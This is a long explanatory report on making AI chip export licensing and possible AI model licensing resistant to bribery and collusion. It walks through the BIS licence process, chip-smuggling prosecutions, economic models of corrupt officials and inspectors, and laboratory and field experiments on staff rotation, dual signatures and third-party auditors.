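# Designing AI licensing and compute controls that resist bribery and insider collusion

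## Who decides on AI chips and AI models, and where they could be corrupted

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, because the same computing power can be used for weapons design and espionage. It does this mainly through export licences, which are government permits to send a controlled item to a named recipient for a declared use. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants these licences and enforces their terms. A government could also license AI models by requiring developers to get permission before they release a powerful one, though the United States does not do this.

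Both kinds of control depend on people whom a company or smuggler can bribe, befriend or hire away. A compliance manager decides whether a customer looks genuine, an official decides whether to approve the sale, and an inspector reports whether the chips are where they should be. Diversion (sending controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared) becomes much easier when one of these people helps or ignores it.

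### The path of one order

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders several hundred Nvidia H200 chips. The seller's compliance team judges the order first, and if it refuses, its employer loses the sale. The team looks up the chip on the US control list, checks the buyer against government blacklists and asks whether the buyer's story is consistent. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes warning signs such as a customer with no history in the business, a data centre without enough power or cooling for the chips, or a payment from a company not named in the shipping papers.

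Chips often reach their user through a server maker or a distributor, so the manufacturer knows less about the final customer. When a contract names the user, every seller further up the chain relies on that contract being genuine. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with buying AI chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida front company with no real role in the chip trade. The defendants allegedly sent the chips to China under fake contracts that named users in Malaysia and Thailand.

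If the papers look right, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which sets out the procedure in *Part 750*. BIS examines the item, the declared use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Within nine days it must ask for missing information, return the application, approve it, announce an intended denial or refer it to other departments. The licensing officer works mostly from a file, and BIS grants licences in reliance on what applicants tell it. A false statement voids the licence, but someone has to discover it first. BIS can check a buyer before the goods ship, but it rarely does. Its *Annual Report to Congress* counts 54 such checks worldwide in fiscal year 2025, against about 30,500 licence applications that the bureau processed in calendar year 2025.

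After a referral, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State have thirty days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite their legal basis, and one that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. When departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a committee that votes by majority, then to a review board chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President.

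This ladder gives some protection against a bribed official, because a single honest department can keep a case open. It gives less protection against an official who does nothing, since a reviewer who lets the thirty days run out helps the applicant without leaving a false document behind. Stalling is also easy to disguise, because the 90-day limit on the whole process is paused while a reviewing department waits for information it has requested from the applicant.

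Once a licence is granted, other US agencies enforce the rules at the point of export by verifying licences and seizing goods, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. Customs officers in Malaysia, and in any country where the cargo changes planes, enforce their own national law and help with American controls only as far as their governments have agreed to. False labels can deceive officers at both export and arrival. Morrison Foerster describe one such case, Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025 and which involved at least $160 million of AI chips. Members of a smuggling network allegedly covered the manufacturer's logo with an invented brand and declared the chips as "adapters".

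The last step is the end-use check, a visit or document review to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the user the exporter named. Export compliance specialists at BIS choose which shipments to check. Export control officers, stationed at US embassies and consulates, make most of the visits, and the specialists then propose a rating. A "favorable" rating closes the matter. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the buyer refused access. An unfavorable or unverified rating should put the buyer on a watch list.

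The checks are few, and BIS has managed them poorly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 checks after shipment in fiscal year 2024, against about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong. That is roughly one check per 10,000 exports, although the total covers goods of every kind and BIS aims its checks at risky ones. Of the 642 checks BIS selected over five years, 99 were still open, and managers learned of this backlog from the auditors. Officers had never carried out 23 of the 99, and in 13 other cases specialists had failed to put buyers with bad results on the watch list.

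The auditors blamed weak supervision and a case system that cannot send reminders. They did not allege bribery, but a file that a smuggler had paid a specialist to leave open would have looked the same. Checks do sometimes catch people. ALX Solutions, a California company, failed a BIS check in Singapore before prosecutors charged its alleged operators in August 2025 with exporting AI chips to China.

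### The US rules in December 2026

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which meant it refused them unless the applicant produced enough evidence to overcome that presumption. On 15 January, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP combines a chip's peak speed with the length in bits of the numbers it handles.

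The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and that the buyer screens its own remote users. An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the deal must test every shipment before export, choosing its own sample from each batch, but the exporter must report the results to BIS. President Trump added a 25% tariff on the same chips when they pass through the United States on their way to certain foreign buyers.

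A separate dispute concerns chip sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, which the Commerce Department said in guidance on 31 May 2026 need a licence. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that the department had left this unclear for a year, and that American firms may have sold an "untold number" of chips in the meantime. FDD has no count, and the January rule already contained a presumption of denial for these buyers, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

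The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in mid-November, and it took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November. As an "interim final rule", it already binds exporters, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so a company that wanted to shape it would have had reason to lobby beyond the licensing office.

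The rule closes a gap in the older controls. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore use them in a data centre in a third country. Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a large volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, or about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. Data centres that already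 serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. Both provisions depend on who owns the customer, which creates a new reason to forge ownership papers. They also make data centre operators responsible for checking the customers who pay them.

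### What a licence for AI models would mean

A model licence would require a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model above some level of capability. The closest equivalent in American law was an export control on the weights of certain models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and are needed to copy it. That control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, and the November 2026 rule removed it. Most oversight of models now relies on voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord of September 2026, on duties to report risks and incidents, and on testing by outsiders.

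If AI models were licensed, whoever wrote the test report would hold much of the power. Company staff would choose which version of the model to submit, a tester would judge it, and an official would decide based on the result. Customs would have no physical shipment to inspect, so the system would depend on the company releasing the same model that was tested.

### Forms of corruption

A *collusive bribe* is a payment for letting the payer break a rule, as when a smuggler pays a customs officer to pass a crate of mislabelled chips. Both sides gain, so neither wants to report it. An *extortive bribe* is a payment that an official demands for something the payer is already entitled to, as when a licensing officer delays a valid application until the exporter pays. Extortion is easier to uncover because the payer is a victim with a reason to complain.

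*Rent* is the extra profit that a licence, or an illegal shipment, brings its holder, and it caps the bribe that can be paid. A smuggler who buys a server for $300,000 and can sell it in China for $400,000 has at most $100,000 to share with officials. Government policy changes the rent from a licence. A volume cap like the one in the January rule raises it by making permitted chips scarcer, while a tariff lowers it by taking part of the legal seller's profit.

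*Discretion* is an official's freedom to decide a case either way without breaking a written rule. Under case-by-case review, two officers could reach opposite answers on the same H200 application and both be within the rules. Senior officials have discretion too. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, says that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and told companies that complained of delays to call him. The report relies on anonymous sources, and a person familiar with the bureau disputed other parts of it. It does not allege bribery. Still, if a phone call can lead to approval, access to the official matters a good deal. The law firm Miller & Chevalier also sees BIS increasingly using export controls as a tool of foreign policy, which makes it harder for outsiders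 to tell whether an odd decision was made for diplomatic reasons.

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, with or without illegal payments. For example, an agency would be captured if its staff, after years of hearing mainly from chip makers, came to see their job as preventing lost chip sales. The *revolving door* is the movement of staff in either direction between a regulator and the firms it regulates. The term often includes moves to law firms that advise those companies. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of BIS under secretary in President Trump's first term, is now a partner at Wiley Rein, which advises companies on export controls. Such moves are common and usually legal.

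### Decision points

The criminal cases show how much money is at stake in these decisions. Operation Gatekeeper involved at least $160 million of chips, and the Supermicro indictment alleges that servers worth $2.5 billion were sent to China through Southeast Asia. The rent is smaller than the value of the goods, but even a 10% rent on the Gatekeeper chips would have left $16 million to share.

Detection is patchier. Since 2025, BIS has had to report to Congress every year on end-use checks and certain licence applications, according to the law firm Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). The licensing part covers companies on two government blacklists, so a newly founded front company would probably not appear in it.

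| Decision | Who decides | What a corrupt decision would be worth | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a doubtful buyer | Seller's compliance team | The profit on the sale, plus a share of the smuggler's rent | Colleagues; a bank that sees payments from an unknown company |
| Name a false end user | Distributor or server maker | The rent on every server diverted | The manufacturer, if it verifies the site; an end-use check |
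| Approve a bad application | BIS licensing officer | The rent on the whole order | Defense, Energy or State, if they study the file |
| Stall a good application | BIS licensing officer | What the delay costs the exporter | The exporter, who may fear to complain |
| Raise no objection | Reviewer at another department | Little alone; much if the other reviewers are inattentive | Hardly anyone, since silence leaves no record of reasons |
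| Settle a disputed or high-profile case | Senior officials, up to the President | Access to a whole market | Dissenting departments, Congress, the press |
| Certify a chip as below the limits | Testing laboratory | Eligibility for case-by-case review, for a whole product line | BIS, if it repeats the test; rival chip makers |
| Pass a mislabelled crate | Customs officer at export or in transit | The rent on one shipment | Nobody, unless a second officer opens the crate |
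| Report that the chips are in place, or leave the check undone | Export control officer or compliance specialist at BIS | The rent on the diverted chips and on the buyer's future orders | A supervisor who follows up; an inspector general, years later |
| Overlook a customer's Chinese parent | Data centre operator | The rental income | The chip supplier or BIS, if they trace the ownership |
| Pass an unsafe model (if licences existed) | Tester or licensing official | An earlier release than competitors manage | Company staff; outside researchers, after release |

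## Economic models of bribery and laboratory tests of them

The standard economic model of bribery also depends mainly on how much a corrupt decision is worth and how likely someone is to notice it. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) treated an official as weighing the gain from a bribe against the job and money at risk, and asked what a government would have to pay such an official to stay honest.

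### The honesty condition

Suppose a licensing officer can expect to earn w over the rest of a government career, but only w0 in the next best job if dismissed for corruption. A smuggler offers a bribe of b. If the officer takes it, investigators find out with probability p, and the officer then loses the job, gives up the bribe and pays a fine of F. If they don't find out, the officer keeps both the job and the bribe.

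An honest officer earns w. A corrupt one earns (1 − p)(w + b) + p(w0 − F) on average. Honesty pays at least as well as corruption when:

p(w − w0) + pF ≥ (1 − p)b

The left side is a corrupt officer's expected loss, and the right side is the officer's expected gain. Dividing both sides by p shows that the lost income and the fine together must be at least (1 − p)/p times the bribe. F also includes prison, valued at the amount the officer would pay to avoid it.

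| Bribe | Loss needed to deter it if p = 0.1 | Loss needed to deter it if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $9 million | $1 million |
| $21.2 million | $190.8 million | $21.2 million |

The larger bribe in the table comes from a criminal case. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that the head of a server dealer received more than $21.2 million in "illicit proceeds" from reselling 74 Nvidia servers, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). That is about $286,000 per server, which is a ceiling on b. The real limit is probably lower, because a smuggler has other people to pay and "proceeds" may include the cost of the servers. Still, 5% of the $21.2 million would cover a $1 million bribe.

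Pay alone cannot deter a bribe of that size when detection is poor. With p at 0.5 and no fine, the officer's job would have to be worth $1 million more than the alternative, or $50,000 a year for twenty years if we ignore interest. With p at 0.1, the premium rises to $450,000 a year. If the officer can hide the bribe from investigators and keep it after a dismissal, the loss needed to deter it rises to b/p, which is $2 million at p = 0.5 and $10 million at p = 0.1.

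Even a detection probability (p) of 0.1 seems too high for a collusive bribe in export control. BIS checks very few shipments, and detecting a bribe is less likely than finding that chips are missing, because an investigator who finds an empty rack still has to work out whether anyone took money to overlook it.

Becker and Stigler also considered when to pay the premium. In their model, an official works for two periods, and the government can set a different wage for each. The wage in the last period has to include the full premium, because the official has no later job to lose. In the first period the official already risks losing that later premium, so (again ignoring interest) the wage only has to match what the official could earn elsewhere. A government can therefore hold back the extra pay as a pension, which the official forfeits if investigators uncover a bribe. This does little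 to deter an official who plans to leave for a chip company after two years and never expected to collect the pension.

Becker and Stigler's other proposed remedy was to give enforcers a share of any compensation that victims win. Export control violations have no obvious victim who could sue the smuggler, so the closest equivalent is a government reward for exposing them.

Some evidence suggests that paying officials more reduces corruption. The experimental economist Klaus Abbink notes that Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2001) found a statistical link between the two. But countries that pay their officials well tend to differ in other ways too, so better courts or a freer press could explain part of the link.

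### Paying an inspector not to collude

In the honesty condition, p is a fixed number, but in practice a smuggler can also bribe the person who does the detecting. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models this possibility with three parties. An agent works for a principal, and a supervisor observes the agent and reports to the principal. In chip controls, the principal could be BIS, the agent could be a data centre that has promised not to resell its chips, and the supervisor could be the officer who visits it.

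Tirole's own example is a factory in which a worker makes parts and an engineer inspects a sample for faults. If the owner can see every payment between the two, he can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a flat salary, which leaves no reason to lie, and cutting the worker's pay when the engineer reports faults. If the worker can pay the engineer in secret, the two can hide faults and split the pay that the worker would have lost. In the extreme case, the reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to employ an engineer.

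The secret payment is often a favour instead of money. Tirole cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a state accounting office and the French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with their workers against management. This illustrates the model more than it proves it, and Tirole calls part of the evidence "casual empiricism". But the model fits some familiar features of organisations. If long relationships help people to collude, employers have a reason to hire outside consultants and to move civil servants between posts. They also have a reason to replace discretion with written rules.

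A scheme is *collusion-proof* if the inspector and the inspected have nothing to gain from a secret deal. Suppose a buyer can make $3 million by reselling chips to China. If an inspector reports the resale, the buyer loses that profit and pays a $3 million fine. The report turns a $3 million gain into a $3 million loss, so the buyer would pay up to $6 million to prevent it. An inspector on a flat salary would gain from any bribe. The scheme is collusion-proof only if the inspector earns at least $6 million for reporting.

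The reward can be smaller if bribes are hard to transfer. Suppose laundering costs and the fear of arrest make each dollar of a bribe worth only fifty cents to the inspector. A $6 million bribe is then worth $3 million to the inspector, and a reward of $3 million is enough. This is a reason to invest in bank monitoring and financial disclosure even if they never catch anyone, since they reduce a bribe's value to the inspector.

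In this model, raising the fine from $3 million to $10 million raises the buyer's silence money from $6 million to $13 million. The higher fine discourages a buyer who expects an honest inspector, but it also lets a dishonest inspector charge more. A government that raises penalties for smuggling without changing what its inspectors stand to gain or lose therefore makes bribery more tempting.

The government would owe a reward of several million dollars only when an inspector found a diversion. If inspectors found one in every hundred visits, a $6 million reward would cost an average of $60,000 per visit. False reports are a harder problem. An inspector who can earn millions by reporting a violation can invent one, or threaten to report an honest data centre unless it pays. If the reward is larger than the buyer's loss, the inspector and the buyer could stage a violation and share the profit.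 Such rewards are safe only when they depend on evidence that an inspector could hide but not fabricate, such as the serial number of a chip that has turned up in China.

An inspector can also take a bribe not to inspect. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to this case. They found that the principal can ignore the problem if inspections are cheap and likely to produce information, presumably because an inspector who is rewarded for findings then has good reason to look. End-use checks fit these conditions poorly because they involve foreign travel and depend on the buyer's cooperation.

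### Second regulators, outside auditors and secret rewards

Few governments would pay inspectors millions of dollars, so economists have looked for cheaper ways to prevent bribery. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modeled a firm supervised by two regulators who each see part of the evidence. Neither regulator knows what the other has found, so neither can tell how much their silence is worth to the firm. This makes a bribe harder to negotiate, so the government can keep both regulators honest with smaller rewards.

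For chips, one office could check serial numbers inside the data centre while another obtained its electricity bills from the power company. If either office could expose the diversion alone, a bribe to one would be wasted unless the buyer also silenced the other. This safeguard fails if the two offices collude. It also requires them to have different evidence. The departments that review a BIS licence application start from the same file, so unless they add intelligence of their own, they all rely on the same possibly forged documents.

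*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares two kinds of auditor. An internal auditor is cheap but may collude with the manager, while an external auditor is expensive but assumed to be honest. A company can combine them by using the internal auditor routinely and sending the external one to a random sample of cases. Regulators call this second, independent inspection a *back-check*, and use it to test whether the first report was true.

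With back-checks, the p in the honesty condition depends on how often inspections are repeated. If BIS repeated one end-use visit in ten and the second inspector always discovered the truth, p would be 0.1, and a first inspector offered a $1 million bribe would need to have $9 million at stake to stay honest. Repeating half the visits would lower the necessary stake to $1 million but require five times as many repeat visits.

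The weak point is the assumption that the external auditor is honest. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, found that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. The January 2026 chip rule has the same problem, since its independent testing laboratories still need customers and an exporter could prefer a lenient one.

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) suggested keeping the size of each inspector's reward secret. In the earlier example, the buyer gains $3 million if nobody reports the diversion and loses $3 million if somebody does. If the reward were instead publicly known to be $3 million for every inspector, the buyer would have to offer at least that much as a bribe, and the diversion would bring no profit. This reward is less than the $6 million needed to rule out every possible deal, but it is enough because the buyer can work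 out the lack of profit in advance.

Secrecy lowers the cost further. Suppose the government gives half its inspectors no reward and spreads the other rewards between zero and $3 million, without telling buyers who gets what. With the right spread, 60% of inspectors would accept a bribe of $1 million. A buyer who offers that amount has a 60% chance of gaining $2 million and a 40% chance of losing $3 million, so the expected profit is zero. The government can set the spread so that every other offer also breaks even on average. The average reward is then about $920,000 instead of $3 million.

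Ortner and Chassang warn that random rewards do not always help, because the outcome depends on what inspectors and criminals already know about each other, which a government cannot observe. The rewards are also hard to keep secret, because an inspector could show a buyer the contract and agree on a price, and civil service pay is usually public. The scheme also allows some corruption by design, since half the inspectors in the example would accept almost any bribe, so it works only if smugglers calculate in advance and decide not to try.

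### Punishing only the official

The victim of an extortive bribe has a reason to complain, but the law in America, Britain, Germany and India treats the giver and the taker of a bribe as equally guilty, so a victim who reports having paid also confesses to a crime. In 2011 the Indian economist Kaushik Basu proposed legal immunity for people who pay for something they are already entitled to. They would also get the money back, and the official would pay a doubled fine. An exporter could then pay for a delayed licence, receive it and report the officer, so an officer who expects this would not ask for money.

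In *Letting the Briber Go Free* (2013), Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues tested the idea with a game in India. One player acted as an official and the other as a citizen entitled to a service. If the official provided the service without asking for a bribe, each received 500 rupees. The official could instead demand a bribe of up to 200 rupees, which lowered the starting amount to 450 rupees each to represent the damage from corruption. A citizen who refused to pay ended up with 50 rupees.

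A citizen who paid the bribe could stay quiet, which left a 5% chance of detection, or report it, which raised the chance to 40%. In one version of the game, each player paid a 250-rupee fine if the bribe was detected. Citizens who cared only about money would then stay quiet, and an official who demanded the maximum could expect about 628 rupees. In another version, only the official paid the fine, and the citizen got the bribe back. Reporting then made financial sense for the citizen, so an official who demanded 200 rupees could expect only about 470 rupees, less than the reward for honesty.

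The players behaved broadly as this reasoning predicts. Under one-sided punishment, citizens reported more often and officials demanded less. But the effect weakened in a third version, where an official who escaped punishment could spend 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen who complained. A fourth version kept this threat but removed the refund. Abbink and colleagues concluded that refunds might not be necessary, because citizens reported mainly for reasons other than money. They also found that weak financial incentives could make the policy less effective, so the experiment does not settle how much a refund matters.

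The threat of retaliation would be serious in export licensing. A chip exporter returns to the same licensing office all the time, unlike a citizen who may need a passport once in ten years, and an officer can slow down the exporter's next application without breaking a rule. The economist Jean Drèze also objected to Basu's plan on the grounds that immunity might make paying bribes seem acceptable, and that in a country with slow courts few victims would expect a report to have any effect.

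The proposal fails for collusive bribes for a more basic reason. A smuggler who reported a bribed customs officer would draw attention to the smuggled goods and close the route for future shipments, and immunity for the bribe would not make up for that. Immunity can even help the smuggler enforce the deal, because he can safely go to the police if the officer takes the money and stops the crate anyway. Abbink and colleagues describe an experiment on collusive bribes by Engel, Görg and Yu in which one-sided punishment increased the number of corrupt exchanges.

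A law based on Basu's idea would therefore have to distinguish exporters that qualified for their licences from those that did not. Case-by-case review makes this difficult, because an exporter with a borderline application for H200 chips may not know whether it was entitled to approval.

### Rotating officials

Neither side of a collusive bribe can take the other to court, so the briber has to trust the official to deliver. The official often hopes for more bribes later. Governments try to break up such relationships by moving staff between posts. Germany issued a directive on staff rotation for its federal administration in 1998, and *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the policy in a laboratory at the University of Bonn.

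In each of thirty rounds, a participant playing a firm could offer an official up to 9 "talers", the game's currency. The experimenters tripled any amount the official accepted. The official then chose between two decisions. An honest decision gave each of them 36 talers. A corrupt one gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the sixteen other people in the session. A bribe of 6 talers could leave both players with 48 talers, while the other participants lost 48 in total. An official who accepted a bribe could still make the honest decision. Each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

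Abbink compared pairs that played together for all thirty rounds with pairs that changed at random every round. Rotation reduced the average offer by 44%, from 2.93 to 1.65 talers. The share of corrupt decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%.

Under rotation, officials rejected bribes about as often as before, but they delivered less often in return. Firms that met a new official each time could not reward a helpful one in the next round, and they offered less. *Staff Rotation* suggests that rotation works by destroying trust between the two sides, and that it may leave officials just as greedy as before.

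Later experiments also suggest that staff rotation can reduce corruption. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, both Chinese and German participants playing officials were more likely to keep a bribe without returning the favour when their partners changed. German participants playing firms also offered bribes less often. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning the favour. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions.

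These results do not mean that rotation would cut bribery in an export office by two thirds. Abbink took the data on fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with the same game, and the comparison covers 18 fixed pairs and nine rotating groups. The players were also anonymous, so a firm could not find out which officials were corrupt. A real smuggler can learn this by hiring a customs broker who knows every officer at a port. Rotation also has drawbacks that the game left out. An officer who moves every two years has less time to learn to recognise a false data centre, and the government has to train a replacement.

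A smuggler can also avoid the need for trust by paying only after the crate arrives. In *Bribery* (Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen, 2016), two participants competed for a prize while a third refereed and could receive bribes from both. The bribes distorted the referee's decision when the referee could keep only the winner's bribe, but not when the referee kept both regardless of who won. In that setting, greed explained the corruption better than a wish to return a favour, which suggests that rotation would be less effective against payments that depend on the result.

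### Requiring two signatures

Many anti-corruption guidelines recommend the "four-eyes principle", under which at least two people must approve a decision. The rationale is that if one official in four would accept a bribe, and two officials decide independently, both will accept only one time in sixteen.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich. Groups had either one official or two and stayed together for ten rounds. A briber could send up to 12 units of money, which the experimenters tripled. The official side could reject the bribe, keep it without returning the favour, or return the favour. Returning the favour gave the briber 16 units, cost the official side 4 and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. Two officials who disagreed could vote again and then exchange messages for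 a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice won, so each had a veto.

Corrupt deals succeeded in 25% of cases with a single official, 47% with two officials who each received the full bribe, and 42% with two who had to share it. Sharing made officials harder to persuade, but bribers responded by offering more.

The computer recorded the officials' first votes and their messages, which showed Schikora how this happened. Among pairs that had to share the bribe, 53% of initial disagreements ended in a corrupt deal, even though the honest official could have blocked it. The figure was 73% among pairs in which each official received the full amount. Most of the messages discussed how to keep the briber paying, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When an official raised that harm, the partner usually answered with an argument about future profits. Pairs were also more likely than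 single officials to turn down small bribes and reward large ones, which taught the briber to pay more.

Several features of the experiment's design worked against the four-eyes principle. The two officials were permanent partners who settled their disagreements in private. Neither could report the other, and Schikora replaced the risk of detection with the fixed cost of 4 units. In the version with the highest corruption rate, the briber could also pay both officials for what it would cost to pay one. The results therefore apply more to close colleagues who share a bribe than to reviews by separate departments that must give their reasons in writing.

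Rules can also require a second signature at the company that might pay the bribe, for instance by having both a sales director and a compliance manager approve a payment. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one*, tested this and found no effect when people played once, but fewer bribes when they played repeatedly. But an experiment by Frank and colleagues (2015) found more corruption with joint decisions, according to Horten's student paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*.

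The results fit the theory of separated regulators better than the multiplication of one quarter by one quarter. The multiplication assumes independent decisions, but people who confer do not decide independently. A second signature on a chip licence is more likely to help if the second official works for a different department, gives a written opinion before seeing the first official's, and cannot know in advance who the first official will be.

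### Students and small stakes

Participants in Abbink's rotation experiment earned about €18 on average, and those in Schikora's earned €14.37. They could lose at most an afternoon's pay. A licensing officer who takes a $1 million bribe could go to prison and lose their pension and reputation. Larger stakes increase both the temptation to take a bribe and the fear of punishment, and we cannot determine which grows faster from experiments with such small stakes.

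The experiments give reason to doubt that people calculate as Becker and Stigler assumed. In Abbink's game, a 0.3% risk of losing a session's earnings of about 1,000 talers was an expected loss of only 3 talers, while a typical bribe brought the official 18. Under the honesty condition, the risk should have deterred almost nobody, yet it significantly reduced bribery when Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner first added it to the game. Participants tended to underestimate the risk of disqualification, so overestimating it cannot explain the result. Perhaps the thought of losing everything frightened them more than the odds justified. Officials with years of experience, who have watched colleagues take money and get away with it, may not react the same way.

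Both Abbink and Schikora described their games in neutral language, without mentioning bribes or officials. This keeps participants from acting out what they think the experimenter wants, but it may also remove the shame that stops some people from taking a bribe. Schikora cites an experiment by Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt (2006) in which the wording made no significant difference. That eases the concern about neutral instructions, but reading the word "bribe" on a screen is a weak substitute for breaking an oath of office.

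The games also assigned a briber to an official, whereas real smugglers choose whom to approach. They can look for an officer with debts, a former colleague or a cousin. An office in which 95% of the staff would refuse any bribe may look very honest in an experiment that pairs people at random, but a patient smuggler could still find enough help among the other 5% to get a shipment through.

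## Field experiments on inspectors, auditors and licences

Economists have also tested anti-corruption measures on working inspectors and auditors, who have more to lose than students in a laboratory. A bribed inspector's report looks just like an honest one, so the best of these studies measured actual conditions independently, for instance by sampling a factory's waste water or digging holes in a new road.

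### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat has about 5% of India's population and 19% of its registered manufacturing output. In the mid-1990s its Pollution Control Board had fewer than 150 technical officers to monitor more than 10,000 plants, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Fighting Pollution with Data* (2016). The state's High Court responded in 1996 by requiring each highly polluting plant to hire a private firm as a third-party auditor every year. The auditor visited in three different seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

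The court saw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. But the plants still chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The board thought so little of the reports that it hardly used them.

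Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the system for 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
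- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, they paid auditors by accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

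Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The contrast was especially clear for particles in chimney smoke. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but 59% of back-check readings were above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

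| Share of smoke readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings probably clustered just under the limit because auditors invented numbers low enough to pass and high enough to look real. Plants complying as cheaply as possible could also have produced that cluster, but it would then have appeared in the back-checks too.

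Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported that about 85% of readings met the standard, while about 56% of the back-check readings at the same plants did. The reform cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some plants in both groups never filed an audit, which could have distorted the comparison, but the reduction was still 19 points after Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this.

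Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned them to the plant. Their honesty depended on the terms of the job, so better auditors do not explain the result. This is encouraging for designers of control systems, since changing a contract is easier than finding more honest people.

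About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Water pollution accounted for most of the reduction, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

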